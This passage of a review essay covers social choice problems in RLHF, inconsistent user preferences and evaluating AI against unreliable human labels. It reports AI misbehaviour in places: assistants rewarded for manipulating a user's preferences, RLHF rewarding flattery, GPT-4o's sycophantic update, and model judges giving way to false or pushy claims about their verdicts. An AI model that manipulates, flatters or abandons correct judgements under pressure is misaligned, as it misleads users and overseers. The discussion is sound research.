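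B now gets the highest score, although A still beats each of the others and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The change happens to favour the answer that is better on average, but it would have happened however strongly people preferred one answer to another. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) consider this sensitivity a particular problem for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer.

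Halpern and colleagues report that developers often reduce several annotators' votes on a pair to one majority label before fitting the scores. This can reverse the result again, because answers then rank by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall below 60 per cent and A would win. Picking a person at random and following her ranking removes this incentive. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example of a method under which nobody can gain by lying.

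The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, unrestricted score for each answer. Real reward models generalise from sparse comparisons, so the theorem may not hold for them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that some models could feel like a "safe average" partly because the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers. This is plausible, but explicit safety training could have the same effect.

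Fitted scores rank answers by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and if a mild further condition holds. The problem is therefore worst when some answers divide people much more than others, as information about grants does.

Developers can look for answers on which people's choices conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version attributed 11 per cent of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on the helpfulness data, 23 per cent when trained on the harmlessness data and 47 per cent when trained on both. On prompts designed to elicit harm, another version scored the harmful answer higher than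 the safe one 32 per cent of the time. Ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13 per cent without changing the model's accuracy on helpfulness. A wide range shows that choices conflict, but not whether annotators had different instructions, different values or trouble making up their minds.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three raters rank three answers as follows:

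| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three people prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The man whose ranking changed from day to day produced the same pattern by himself. A reward model can't rank the answers in either case.

If three raters each rank three answers at random, a cycle appears about 6 per cent of the time, and the chance rises with more answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) analyses how likely cycles are, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) interprets its result to mean that reward-based training is statistically fragile. The rate among real annotators may differ, because people tend to agree much more than random rankings do. A cycle among poor answers does little harm if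 most people agree on the best answer.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids all such problems. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete, transitive group ranking while meeting these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
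- No one person's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the condition about A and B, since adding C changed which of them came first. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so a developer who knew how strongly people felt, on a common scale, could average their values instead. Even with only rankings, some groups have no problem, because any sensible rule will work if all the raters agree.

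### How much average value is lost

Picking the wrong answer matters little if it is nearly as good as the best one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by dividing the highest average value a model could have achieved by the average value it did achieve. They call the worst case of this ratio the distortion. A distortion of 2 means users could get as little as half the possible benefit.

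They assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses by the exponential formula with the same β. Under this assumption, randomness lets strong preferences count for more. In the admissions example with only A and B, the choices would be:

| β | Well-off users pick A | Low-income users pick A | All users pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 2% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% |

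At β = 5, the well-off users choose inconsistently because their preference is mild, so B, the better answer, wins and gets the higher fitted score. At β = 20 or 50, A wins and users get 0.40 on average, whereas B would have given them 0.66, or 1.65 times as much.

Randomness in people's choices does not always make it possible to recover which answer they value most on average. Suppose 20 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At β = 5, the first group picks the special answer 99 per cent of the time and the second group picks it 38 per cent of the time. Overall, the special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other answer, so one can't tell from the data which is special. Its average value is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the average of 0.08 for each of the others.

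Using populations like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(-β))/(1 - exp(-β))

however many people take part. They also prove that RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this expression if training can move the model as far as it likes:

| β | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
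|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When developers restrict how far training can move a model, as they normally do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where annotators mostly compare answers with a popular one that the model hardly ever gives and that training can't make common. The scores fit those comparisons well but rank the other two answers in the wrong order, so training pushes the model towards the worse one. The case requires a large mismatch between the answers annotators see and those the model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when both sets of answers come from the same source, which is a natural way to collect comparisons.

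These are worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit real users lose. Gölz and colleagues also infer that the top model on Chatbot Arena could be much less useful on average than one ranked below it. Their assumptions imply this is possible, but they have not measured whether it is true.

Giving everyone the same β is a strong assumption, because it lets a developer treat consistency as a measure of strength of preference. If low-income users in the example were tired and chose carelessly, their strong preference would look mild. Asking each person more questions would help in principle, but even many judgements of the same pair would reveal only β multiplied by the difference in value, and a developer would still have to separate the two.

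### Training without a single score

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a method that can represent cycles. Developers train a model to predict how often people would prefer one answer to another, without giving either answer a score. They then look for a policy, a rule for how often to give each answer, that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

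This is a game between two policies, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. For the three raters with a majority cycle, the equilibrium policy gives X, Y and Z a third of the time each. People then prefer its answer to any rival policy's half the time. One drawback is that two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance.

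Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion guarantee, even when developers restrict how far training can move the model. Nash learning can still miss the answer that is best on average. If the 60 per cent of users who are well off always pick A, it gives everyone A, including the low-income students who need to know about grants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some connections between such methods and voting theory come from preprints and are not yet settled practice.

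Another option is to give different people different answers. If half of users value only A and the other half value only B, any policy that treats them alike achieves half the possible benefit, while one that gives each user the answer they value achieves all of it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to predefined groups that may overlap, such as students and people on low incomes. It proves that one policy can approach the best possible guarantee for every group at once, using a single comparison from each user. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning almost no loss. Small groups need more data. For the same guarantee, a group with 1 per cent of users requires roughly 100 times as many users in total as a group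 that includes everyone.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure the results. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This is an early test, with only four options and simulated choices. It also assumes that the same rating from different people reflects equally strong preferences, which can't be checked from their choices alone.

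## What an AI system should aim at when preferences are inconsistent

Suppose Maya asks an AI assistant one Sunday to help her save £300 a month towards a flat, and to refuse if she later asks for help spending the money. Every evening she asks it to help her buy clothes or book a restaurant, and tells it to forget what she said on Sunday. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example about healthy eating and fast food. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) lists evidence of inconsistent preferences in grocery shopping, charitable giving and film choice.

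We can't tell from Maya's requests alone whether she wants to save and keeps failing to, or wants to enjoy her evenings and merely thinks she ought to save. The assistant's designer still has to decide what it should aim at. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed at least five answers.

### Doing what she asks now

The assistant should carry out Maya's latest request, because the money is hers and adults may change their minds. Only her present self will experience this evening, so her present view of it should count, and nobody else has a better claim to decide. According to Carroll and colleagues, many recommender systems come close to following the user's latest preference, because they score each recommendation by how the user responds at the time. Sugden (2021) defends a related view that puts opportunity before welfare. On a view like his, the assistant should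 keep both saving and spending open to Maya, without working out which does her more good.

But Maya also made Sunday's request, and it was specifically about evenings. An assistant that always obeys the latest request can't give her the help she asked for. The time of a request can also affect it for reasons that have little to do with the options. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon than after lunch, presumably because they were hungrier.

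Infante and colleagues point out that this result doesn't show which choice was right. People who have just had lunch may underrate how much they will enjoy a chocolate bar when hungry, and Maya may forget on Sundays how much she enjoys going out. If she wants to restrict her later choices, she can open a savings account that requires notice for withdrawals. A designer who takes this position could still have the assistant ask her again before a purchase she can't return, in case she changes her mind.

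### Counting only the choices that agree

In 2009 the economists Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, proposed ranking X above Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available. Economists normally respect people's choices when they assess welfare. If two choices conflict, following one means overruling the other, so a criterion that never overrules a choice can use only the comparisons on which her choices agree. For Maya, these might be:

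| Options | Sunday morning | Weekday evening | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 in savings, or a £60 coat | Savings | Coat | None |
| The coat for £60, or the same coat for £80 | £60 | £60 | £60 above £80 |
| Cancelling an unused gym membership, or keeping it | Cancel | Cancel | Cancelling above keeping |

The ranking can't run in a circle as long as she would choose something from any set of options. Suppose it put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. If someone offered her all three, X would rule out Y, Y would rule out Z and Z would rule out X, so she would choose nothing. The annotator whose preferences among three AI answers ran in a circle would presumably pick one of the three, say X. That choice conflicts with her choice of Z over X, so the criterion leaves X and Z unranked, which breaks the circle.

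The drawback is that Maya gets no ranking on the one question she raised. Bernheim and Rangel suggest dropping choices people make when their attention, understanding or ability to do what they intend is impaired. If Maya has had several drinks whenever she shops in the evening, dropping those choices would put savings above the coat. If she is merely tired, somebody has to use something other than her choices to decide whether tiredness disqualifies them.

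A defender can reply that an incomplete ranking accurately describes someone whose choices conflict, and that filling the gap would mean inventing a preference. Sugden has also criticised this kind of welfare economics, but *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives his criticism. A designer who adopts the framework would have the assistant find the cheaper coat, cancel the gym membership and otherwise leave Maya's options open. Leaving them open is hard, because keeping her money in an instant-access account gives her more options this evening but may put a flat out of reach in two years.

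### Reconstructing what she would want

Another approach is to work out what Maya would choose if she made no mistakes. Infante and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term for this, preference purification. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, want policies to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The argument runs:

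1. A person is the judge of her own good.
2. Some of her choices are mistakes by her own standards.
3. Without those mistakes, her choices would be consistent.
4. An assistant that follows these corrected choices therefore respects her judgement, even when it turns down a request.

Economists have developed a method for doctors to correct inconsistent preferences. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier gave conflicting answers to questions about risky treatments. The doctor estimates how much the patient's answers distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses, removes both effects and acts on the preferences that remain. An AI developer could correct annotators' ratings in a similar way. But the method treats the extra weight on losses as an error, when the patient may in fact care more about losses.

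Infante and colleagues reject the third premise. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth. If they don't, he can take whichever item is more prominent, as Joe does, without breaking any principle of reasoning. Joe may therefore have no hidden consistent preference. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification relies on an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser inside each person, and that psychology gives no reason to expect such an agent to exist.

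The argument also applies to Maya. She could know her balance, the price of flats and how much she will enjoy dinner, and still not know how many dinners are worth giving up to move a year earlier. Supposing she also had "complete self-control" doesn't help, because we would have to assume that saving is her real aim and spending is the lapse, when someone who finds it hard to relax might need self-control to go out.

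*The econ within or the econ above* argues in reply that purification needs no inner agent if it rests on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how she reasons. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't determine what the assistant should do, because always saving and always spending are both consistent.

Purification works best where the mistake is obvious. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity is making a mistake. If Maya thinks she has £500 left this month and actually has £50, the assistant should tell her and then defer to her decision. If she still wants to save on Sundays and spend in the evenings, there is no mistake left for purification to correct.

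### Aiming at her welfare

Hausman thinks that satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones, is not what makes a life go well. Preferences are usually good evidence of what benefits people, but people may want something because of a false belief or knowingly act against their own interests. He therefore supports purification only as a way of measuring welfare. If he is right, Maya's conflicting requests are conflicting evidence of what would benefit her, and the assistant can look for more evidence. It might find that £3,000 in savings would protect her if she lost her job, while saving more would make little difference. It would then help her save the first £3,000 and after that stop objecting to restaurants, although she did not ask for this plan either on Sunday or in the evening.

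The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate for the sake of her health, even though the child isn't mistaken about what she wants. An assistant that refuses to order Maya's coat treats her in much the same way.

Thaler and Sunstein reply that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and if position decides what customers take, there is no earlier preference to respect. The assistant likewise has to list Maya's options in some order. This justifies choosing the order with her welfare in mind, but not refusing to buy the coat. Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves a person in control of her decision, from exploiting flaws in how she decides. The assistant could tell Maya that the coat costs as much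 as she saves in six days, and then order it.

Measuring her welfare is also difficult. Bernheim argues that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both raise serious conceptual problems. Infante and colleagues note that people's satisfaction with their lives depends on what they are thinking about, so Maya might give one answer after checking her savings and another after dinner. The designer would also have to choose whether to measure how her evenings felt at the time or how she remembers them.

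### Following a standard for assistants

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. People form preferences from values and reasons, revise them as they learn, and sometimes have none between two options. An assistant therefore can't rely on preferences to decide what to do when they conflict or when people have none. Annotators mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than report what they want for themselves, so their choices are evidence about a standard for good answers. The paper concludes that developers should align each system with norms suited to its role that the people concerned have negotiated and agreed on. It still considers preferences an adequate target for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against comfort.

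One suggestion is that a general assistant should aim to act as a good human assistant would. It wouldn't claim to be certain what someone wants, and it would admit that some options are hard to compare and respect the person's right to decide. It would also pay attention to the values behind a request, let those values develop without manipulating them, and consider other people.

Some of these norms conflict in Maya's case. Respecting her right to decide favours ordering the coat, while attention to the values behind her requests may favour refusing. Someone has to decide which norm comes first, but people's views about how assistants should behave may be as sensitive to wording and mood as their other answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive standard and leave people to decide on one collectively. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that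 such processes could worsen inequality because they require communities to work out and communicate their values, which some have fewer means to do.

The best reply is that a written standard lets people see the rule in advance and object to it. Suppose the standard requires assistants to keep to any spending limit a user sets for herself, and to let her remove it with 24 hours' notice. Maya may dislike the rule one evening, but she could have read it on Sunday and chosen not to set a limit. The designer would test the assistant against the rule instead of asking Maya each evening whether she liked its answer. Developers also have to train assistants to follow the standard. OpenAI's published standard already ruled out sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

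### A statistical case against copying people

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) also argues that developers should rely more on explicit principles. It objects to training models before release to match observed human behaviour, which includes RLHF. The people who supply the data may differ from those who will use the system, and researchers may not record important influences on the answers people give. More data of the same kind won't fix either problem. People also react to the systems that learn from them, since reading one AI answer can affect how someone judges the next.

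Rodemann and colleagues add that people often choose intransitively even though they accept transitivity as a principle, so a model that copies their choices will also copy these lapses. Preference reversals would support the argument better, because there is no strong evidence that many people have cyclic preferences.

They recommend training on explicit principles, applying explicit rules to a model after training, or examining how a trained model works and correcting it. In one of their examples, the method of questioning enforces transitivity. If someone ranks X above Y and Y above Z, the program infers that she ranks X above Z without asking her. The resulting record is always consistent, but if her choices are circular (X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X), it depends on the order of the questions. Asking about X and Y and then Y and Z puts X first, while asking about Y and Z and then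 Z and X puts Y first and X last.

Rodemann and colleagues' case study compares two ways of choosing each next word from GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. One method produced text that was statistically more similar to human writing (87 against 83 on a 100-point measure). The other scored higher on a formula that rewards coherence and variety (90 against 82), and human evaluators preferred its text for coherence 66 per cent of the time. This is evidence against imitating human writing, but not against learning from human ratings, because the study used human ratings to decide which text was better. Rodemann and colleagues also acknowledge that InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, performed better than larger models and cost less.

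Explicit principles help most where people agree on them. Nearly everyone accepts transitivity, but it doesn't determine whether Maya's assistant should put saving above spending.

### When the assistant can change what she wants

Maya's preferences change with the time of day, but the assistant might also change them. Carroll and colleagues study this by letting a person's reward function change in response to what a system does. They count a change as influence if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

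Suppose the assistant can either remind Maya about the flat every evening or play down the flat and encourage her to spend. While she cares about the flat, she rates an evening of reminders 2 and an evening of encouragement -10. After one evening of encouragement she stops caring about the flat, and from then on she rates encouragement 5. Over 30 evenings, the totals depend on whose ratings the designer uses:

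| Who rates the evenings | Reminders | Encouragement to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Maya as she is each evening | 30 × 2 = 60 | -10 + 29 × 5 = 135 |
| Maya as she is at the end | 30 × 2 = 60 | 30 × 5 = 150 |
| Maya as she was on the first Sunday | 30 × 2 = 60 | 30 × (-10) = -300 |

An assistant that maximises either of the first two totals will talk Maya out of wanting the flat, even if it has no intention of manipulating her, because she is easier to please and gives higher ratings once her preference has changed. With ratings at the time, encouragement overtakes reminders on the sixth evening. With ratings at the end, encouragement scores higher even if there is only one evening, because her original preference no longer counts.

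Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles the second row, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement. The comparison simplifies RLHF a good deal, but it helps explain why training can reward flattery or a confident tone.

Using the first Sunday's ratings avoids the problem here but creates others. If the designer had recorded Maya's preferences one evening instead, the assistant would keep encouraging her to spend even after she changed her mind. Aiming at a person's original preferences can also give a system an incentive to influence them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he comes to dislike and keeps him there.

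Planning for a shorter period does not reliably help either. An assistant that considered only this evening's rating would stick to reminders, since 2 is more than -10. But a recommender system that considers only the next click will favour clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their own proposal allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In many situations, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this condition. The assistant could find Maya a lower price for a coat she was going to buy anyway, unless bargains led her to buy more. It couldn't remind her about the flat if, once she no longer cared about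 it, she would find the reminders worse than silence.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement about Maya is factual, and a designer could investigate it by watching what she does and asking her later. The rest would remain even if the designer knew everything about her:

| Aim | What evidence could show | What would remain to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Her present request | Whether she still wants the coat the next morning | Whether Sunday's instruction should bind her on Tuesday |
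| Choices that agree | Which of her choices change with the time of day | How tired she must be before a choice stops counting |
| Her corrected preference | What she chooses once she knows her balance | Whether saving or spending is the lapse |
| Her welfare | Whether savings reduce her worries about money | How much worry an evening out is worth |
| A standard for assistants | Whether users understand the rule and accept it | Whose agreement the rule needs |

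Carroll and colleagues make the same division clear by assuming the designer already knows every preference a person could have and how each action would change it. Even then, they find no objective that works in all cases. They point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems harmful or welcome. If Maya were saving so anxiously that she never saw her friends, talking her out of it might be good advice, yet every rating in the table could stay the same.

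A designer can avoid some of these choices by asking Maya about the conflict, once on a Sunday and once in the evening. If she accepts a limit of £20 an evening both times, the assistant can follow that limit without deciding which of her preferences is the real one. If she asks for a strict limit on Sunday but no limit when asked in the evening, the designer has to choose, and should tell her which request the assistant will follow before she starts relying on it.

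## Evaluating AI decisions against an unreliable human benchmark

Once a designer has chosen an AI system's goal, she has to measure how well the system meets it. A common test is to compare its decisions with people's and report how often they agree. If people are often wrong, this test can rank a worse system above a better one.

### When agreement is the wrong score

Suppose doctors label 1,000 scans as healthy or diseased, and all get the same 200 wrong because they have learned to overlook the same faint sign. One AI system labels every scan correctly. Another has learned to predict the doctors' labels, and differs from them at random on 5 per cent of scans.

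| | System that is always right | System that copies the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label, and both are right | 800 | 760 |
| Agrees with the label, and both are wrong | 0 | 190 |
| Disagrees, and the system is right | 200 | 10 |
| Disagrees, and the label is right | 0 | 40 |
| Agreement with the doctors | 80% | 95% |
| Correct answers | 100% | 77% |

Anyone who judged by agreement with the doctors would choose the copy. Adding more doctors would not help, because they would all give the same labels, and their agreement with one another would make the labels look trustworthy.

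For yes-or-no questions, one can work out how much an agreement score reveals. If the labels are right on a share q of cases and the system agrees with them on a share A, and both shares are at least one half, then

A + q - 1 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 - |A - q|

With labels that are right 80 per cent of the time, the limits are:

| Agreement with the labels | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
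|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

If 80 per cent of the human labels are correct, a system that agrees with them 95 per cent of the time can be right at most 85 per cent of the time. A system that agrees with them 80 per cent of the time could be right anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and the agreement score doesn't show where in that range it falls.

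Agreement works much better if the doctors' errors are independent of the system's. Suppose each label has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, whatever the scan shows. No system can copy errors like these, and one with accuracy c will on average agree with the labels on a share

0.8c + 0.2(1 - c) = 0.2 + 0.6c

Even a perfect system agrees with the human benchmark only 80 per cent of the time, while one that is right on 77 per cent of scans agrees about 66 per cent of the time. The better system still scores higher, and a developer who knows the benchmark's error rate can calculate a system's accuracy from its agreement rate.

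Real labels usually contain both kinds of error. Shared errors matter most when a system might detect something that people miss. Rodemann and colleagues warn that fitting AI to human behaviour can limit scientific discovery by confining systems to human perspectives. Scoring systems by their agreement with people has a similar effect, because it counts a correct discovery as a mistake if people have missed it.

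### Fourteen experts and five diet plans

A nutrition study shows how easily the two kinds of error can be confused. In *Med-Diet*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes diet plans for people with chronic diseases by combining the language model DeepSeek-R1 with clinical guidelines and a fixed output template. Fourteen experts rated its plans for 79 real patients alongside plans from four general-purpose models, without knowing which system wrote each plan. On a scale from 1 to 5, Med-Diet averaged 4.09 and DeepSeek-R1 alone came second with 3.60.

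The experts agreed poorly. Their intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from the plans rather than the raters, was 0.29 for common diseases, 0.17 for rare ones and 0.12 for patients with several conditions. Wang and colleagues argue that the low agreement doesn't undermine the ranking, because all the models were rated under identical conditions and random error therefore favours none of them and only makes real differences harder to detect.

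The argument holds for independent noise, but not for a bias that the experts share. Med-Diet's template required general principles, a detailed daily plan and safety precautions, while the other models were asked only for a daily plan with its calories and nutrients. Suppose the plans from Med-Diet and DeepSeek-R1 were equally sound, but every expert gave an extra half point for the fuller layout. Med-Diet would then lead by half a point, which is about its actual lead. Hiding the systems' names doesn't prevent this bias, because the experts can still see the layout. Low agreement doesn't rule it out either, since experts can prefer the same layout and still disagree about everything else.

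Differences in experts' tastes also make the comparison between systems less certain. The statistical analysis allowed for experts who were harsh or generous towards all plans, but not for experts who were partial to one system's style. If this partiality varied between experts with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, then with 14 experts it would add an uncertainty of at least 0.6/√14, or about 0.16, to the gap between two systems. The study reports a standard error of 0.03. Med-Diet's lead over DeepSeek-R1 would probably remain, but low agreement doesn't automatically make a test cautious, contrary to what Wang and colleagues claim.

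The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the guidelines, the template or something else improved the ratings. Putting all five plans into the same layout would have helped, as would counting errors that don't depend on taste. For example, they noticed that GPT-4o sometimes recommended iodine-rich kelp soup to patients with an overactive thyroid. They suggest that future studies check plans against guidelines automatically.

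### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Another way to avoid relying on human labels is to look at what happened after the decision. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, and the decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; final version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to make this prediction, mainly using cases from New York City. They wanted to know whether the algorithm could do better than the judges, so scoring it by how often it agreed with them would have been pointless.

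But the outcome data are incomplete. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have returned to court. Likewise, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes this difficulty, which arises whenever earlier decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see.

The researchers' solution uses the differences between judges. Suppose cases reach judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Out of every 100 defendants, the lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 fail to return to court. The strict judges release 80, of whom 15 fail to return. The algorithm then jails the ten defendants it rates as riskiest among the lenient judges' 90. If six of those ten had failed to return, 12 failures remain among the other 80, compared with the strict judges' 15.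 The algorithm would have jailed as many people as the strict judges and prevented more failures. Every outcome in the comparison is known because the lenient judges released all 90.

This method can test only which defendants to jail beyond those the lenient judges already jail. It can't show which of the people in jail would have been safe to release. To address that, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a policy that followed the algorithm's ranking for everyone. It could reduce crime, which in the main analysis meant failing to return to court, by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. The simulation used the behaviour of released defendants with similar records to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. If judges jailed some people for good reasons that the records don't show,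 these figures are too optimistic. Real judges might also overrule the algorithm.

The evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the gain. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, says that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. The results suggested that judges treat uninformative details as evidence.

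### What an outcome leaves out

Bail decisions involve more than whether a defendant will appear in court. Judges may care more about violent crime than about missed hearings, or may want to avoid widening racial inequality. An algorithm that predicts missed hearings better than judges do could still do worse on these other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of them and found that the simulated gains extended to violent crime and were possible while reducing racial disparities.

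They could check these aims because the data recorded crimes and race. Even then, discrimination is hard to measure, because the data can't show how many of the jailed defendants in each group would have returned to court. Other concerns may not appear in the data, such as a defendant losing her job while in jail. She may also have a claim to an explanation of the decision and a hearing before someone who can change his mind, even if neither makes the prediction more accurate. Her later behaviour can't show whether a procedure respects her dignity, because that depends on how the court treats her.

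None of this makes the judges' decisions a better benchmark. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may be protecting a value that the algorithm ignores, or may have misjudged the risk. The researchers advise specifying the scope of the payoffs, which means stating what consequences count before comparing the judges' decisions with the algorithm's.

### Breast screening with two years of follow-up

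Breast screening has a similar problem with missing outcomes. Doctors investigate the women whose scans look suspicious, so a cancer that everyone overlooks doesn't show up at first. Researchers can find many of these cancers by waiting for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, interval cancers are typically more aggressive, and their frequency is a central measure of how well screening works.

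The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI system assigned scans to one or two radiologists according to risk and marked suspicious areas. The trial's final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, gives the earlier detection rates:

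| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

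There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, which the university reported in its headline as fewer missed cancers. But the ratio of the two rates, 0.88, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse, a ratio of 1.20, and the result met that standard. This is valuable for a method that saves so much work, but it doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. There were also fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers with AI support, though Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

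The rise in sensitivity also needs care. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

with AI support: 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 1.4 more than screening without AI, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have been about 78.4 per cent. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up, ideally including a count of deaths, would help to show how much the women gained.

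The trial is much more informative than an agreement score. If researchers had graded the AI system on whether it agreed with two radiologists, every additional cancer it helped to find would have counted against it. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, which is how clinics would use it, so the results provide little evidence about how AI would do alone.

### Language models as judges

Most AI output has no later outcome to check it against, and human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often have one language model grade another's answers. They hope a model judge will be more consistent than people, but the evidence is mixed.

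Wu adapted the experiment in which annotators had to defend an answer they had rejected, and used it to test 15 models. Each model compared two answers and gave its reasons, and was then calmly told that it had preferred the other one. Nine of the models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. This was an easy test, because a model could look up its earlier verdict in the conversation. When the earlier turn contained only the verdict and no reasons, four models did significantly worse. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 51.7 per cent of the false statements, up from 1.5 per cent. Six models still objected almost every time.

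When a user openly challenged a verdict, the typical model gave way in 91 per cent of cases. A developer can avoid this by recording the verdict and ending the conversation, so the result matters most for AI judges that people can argue with.

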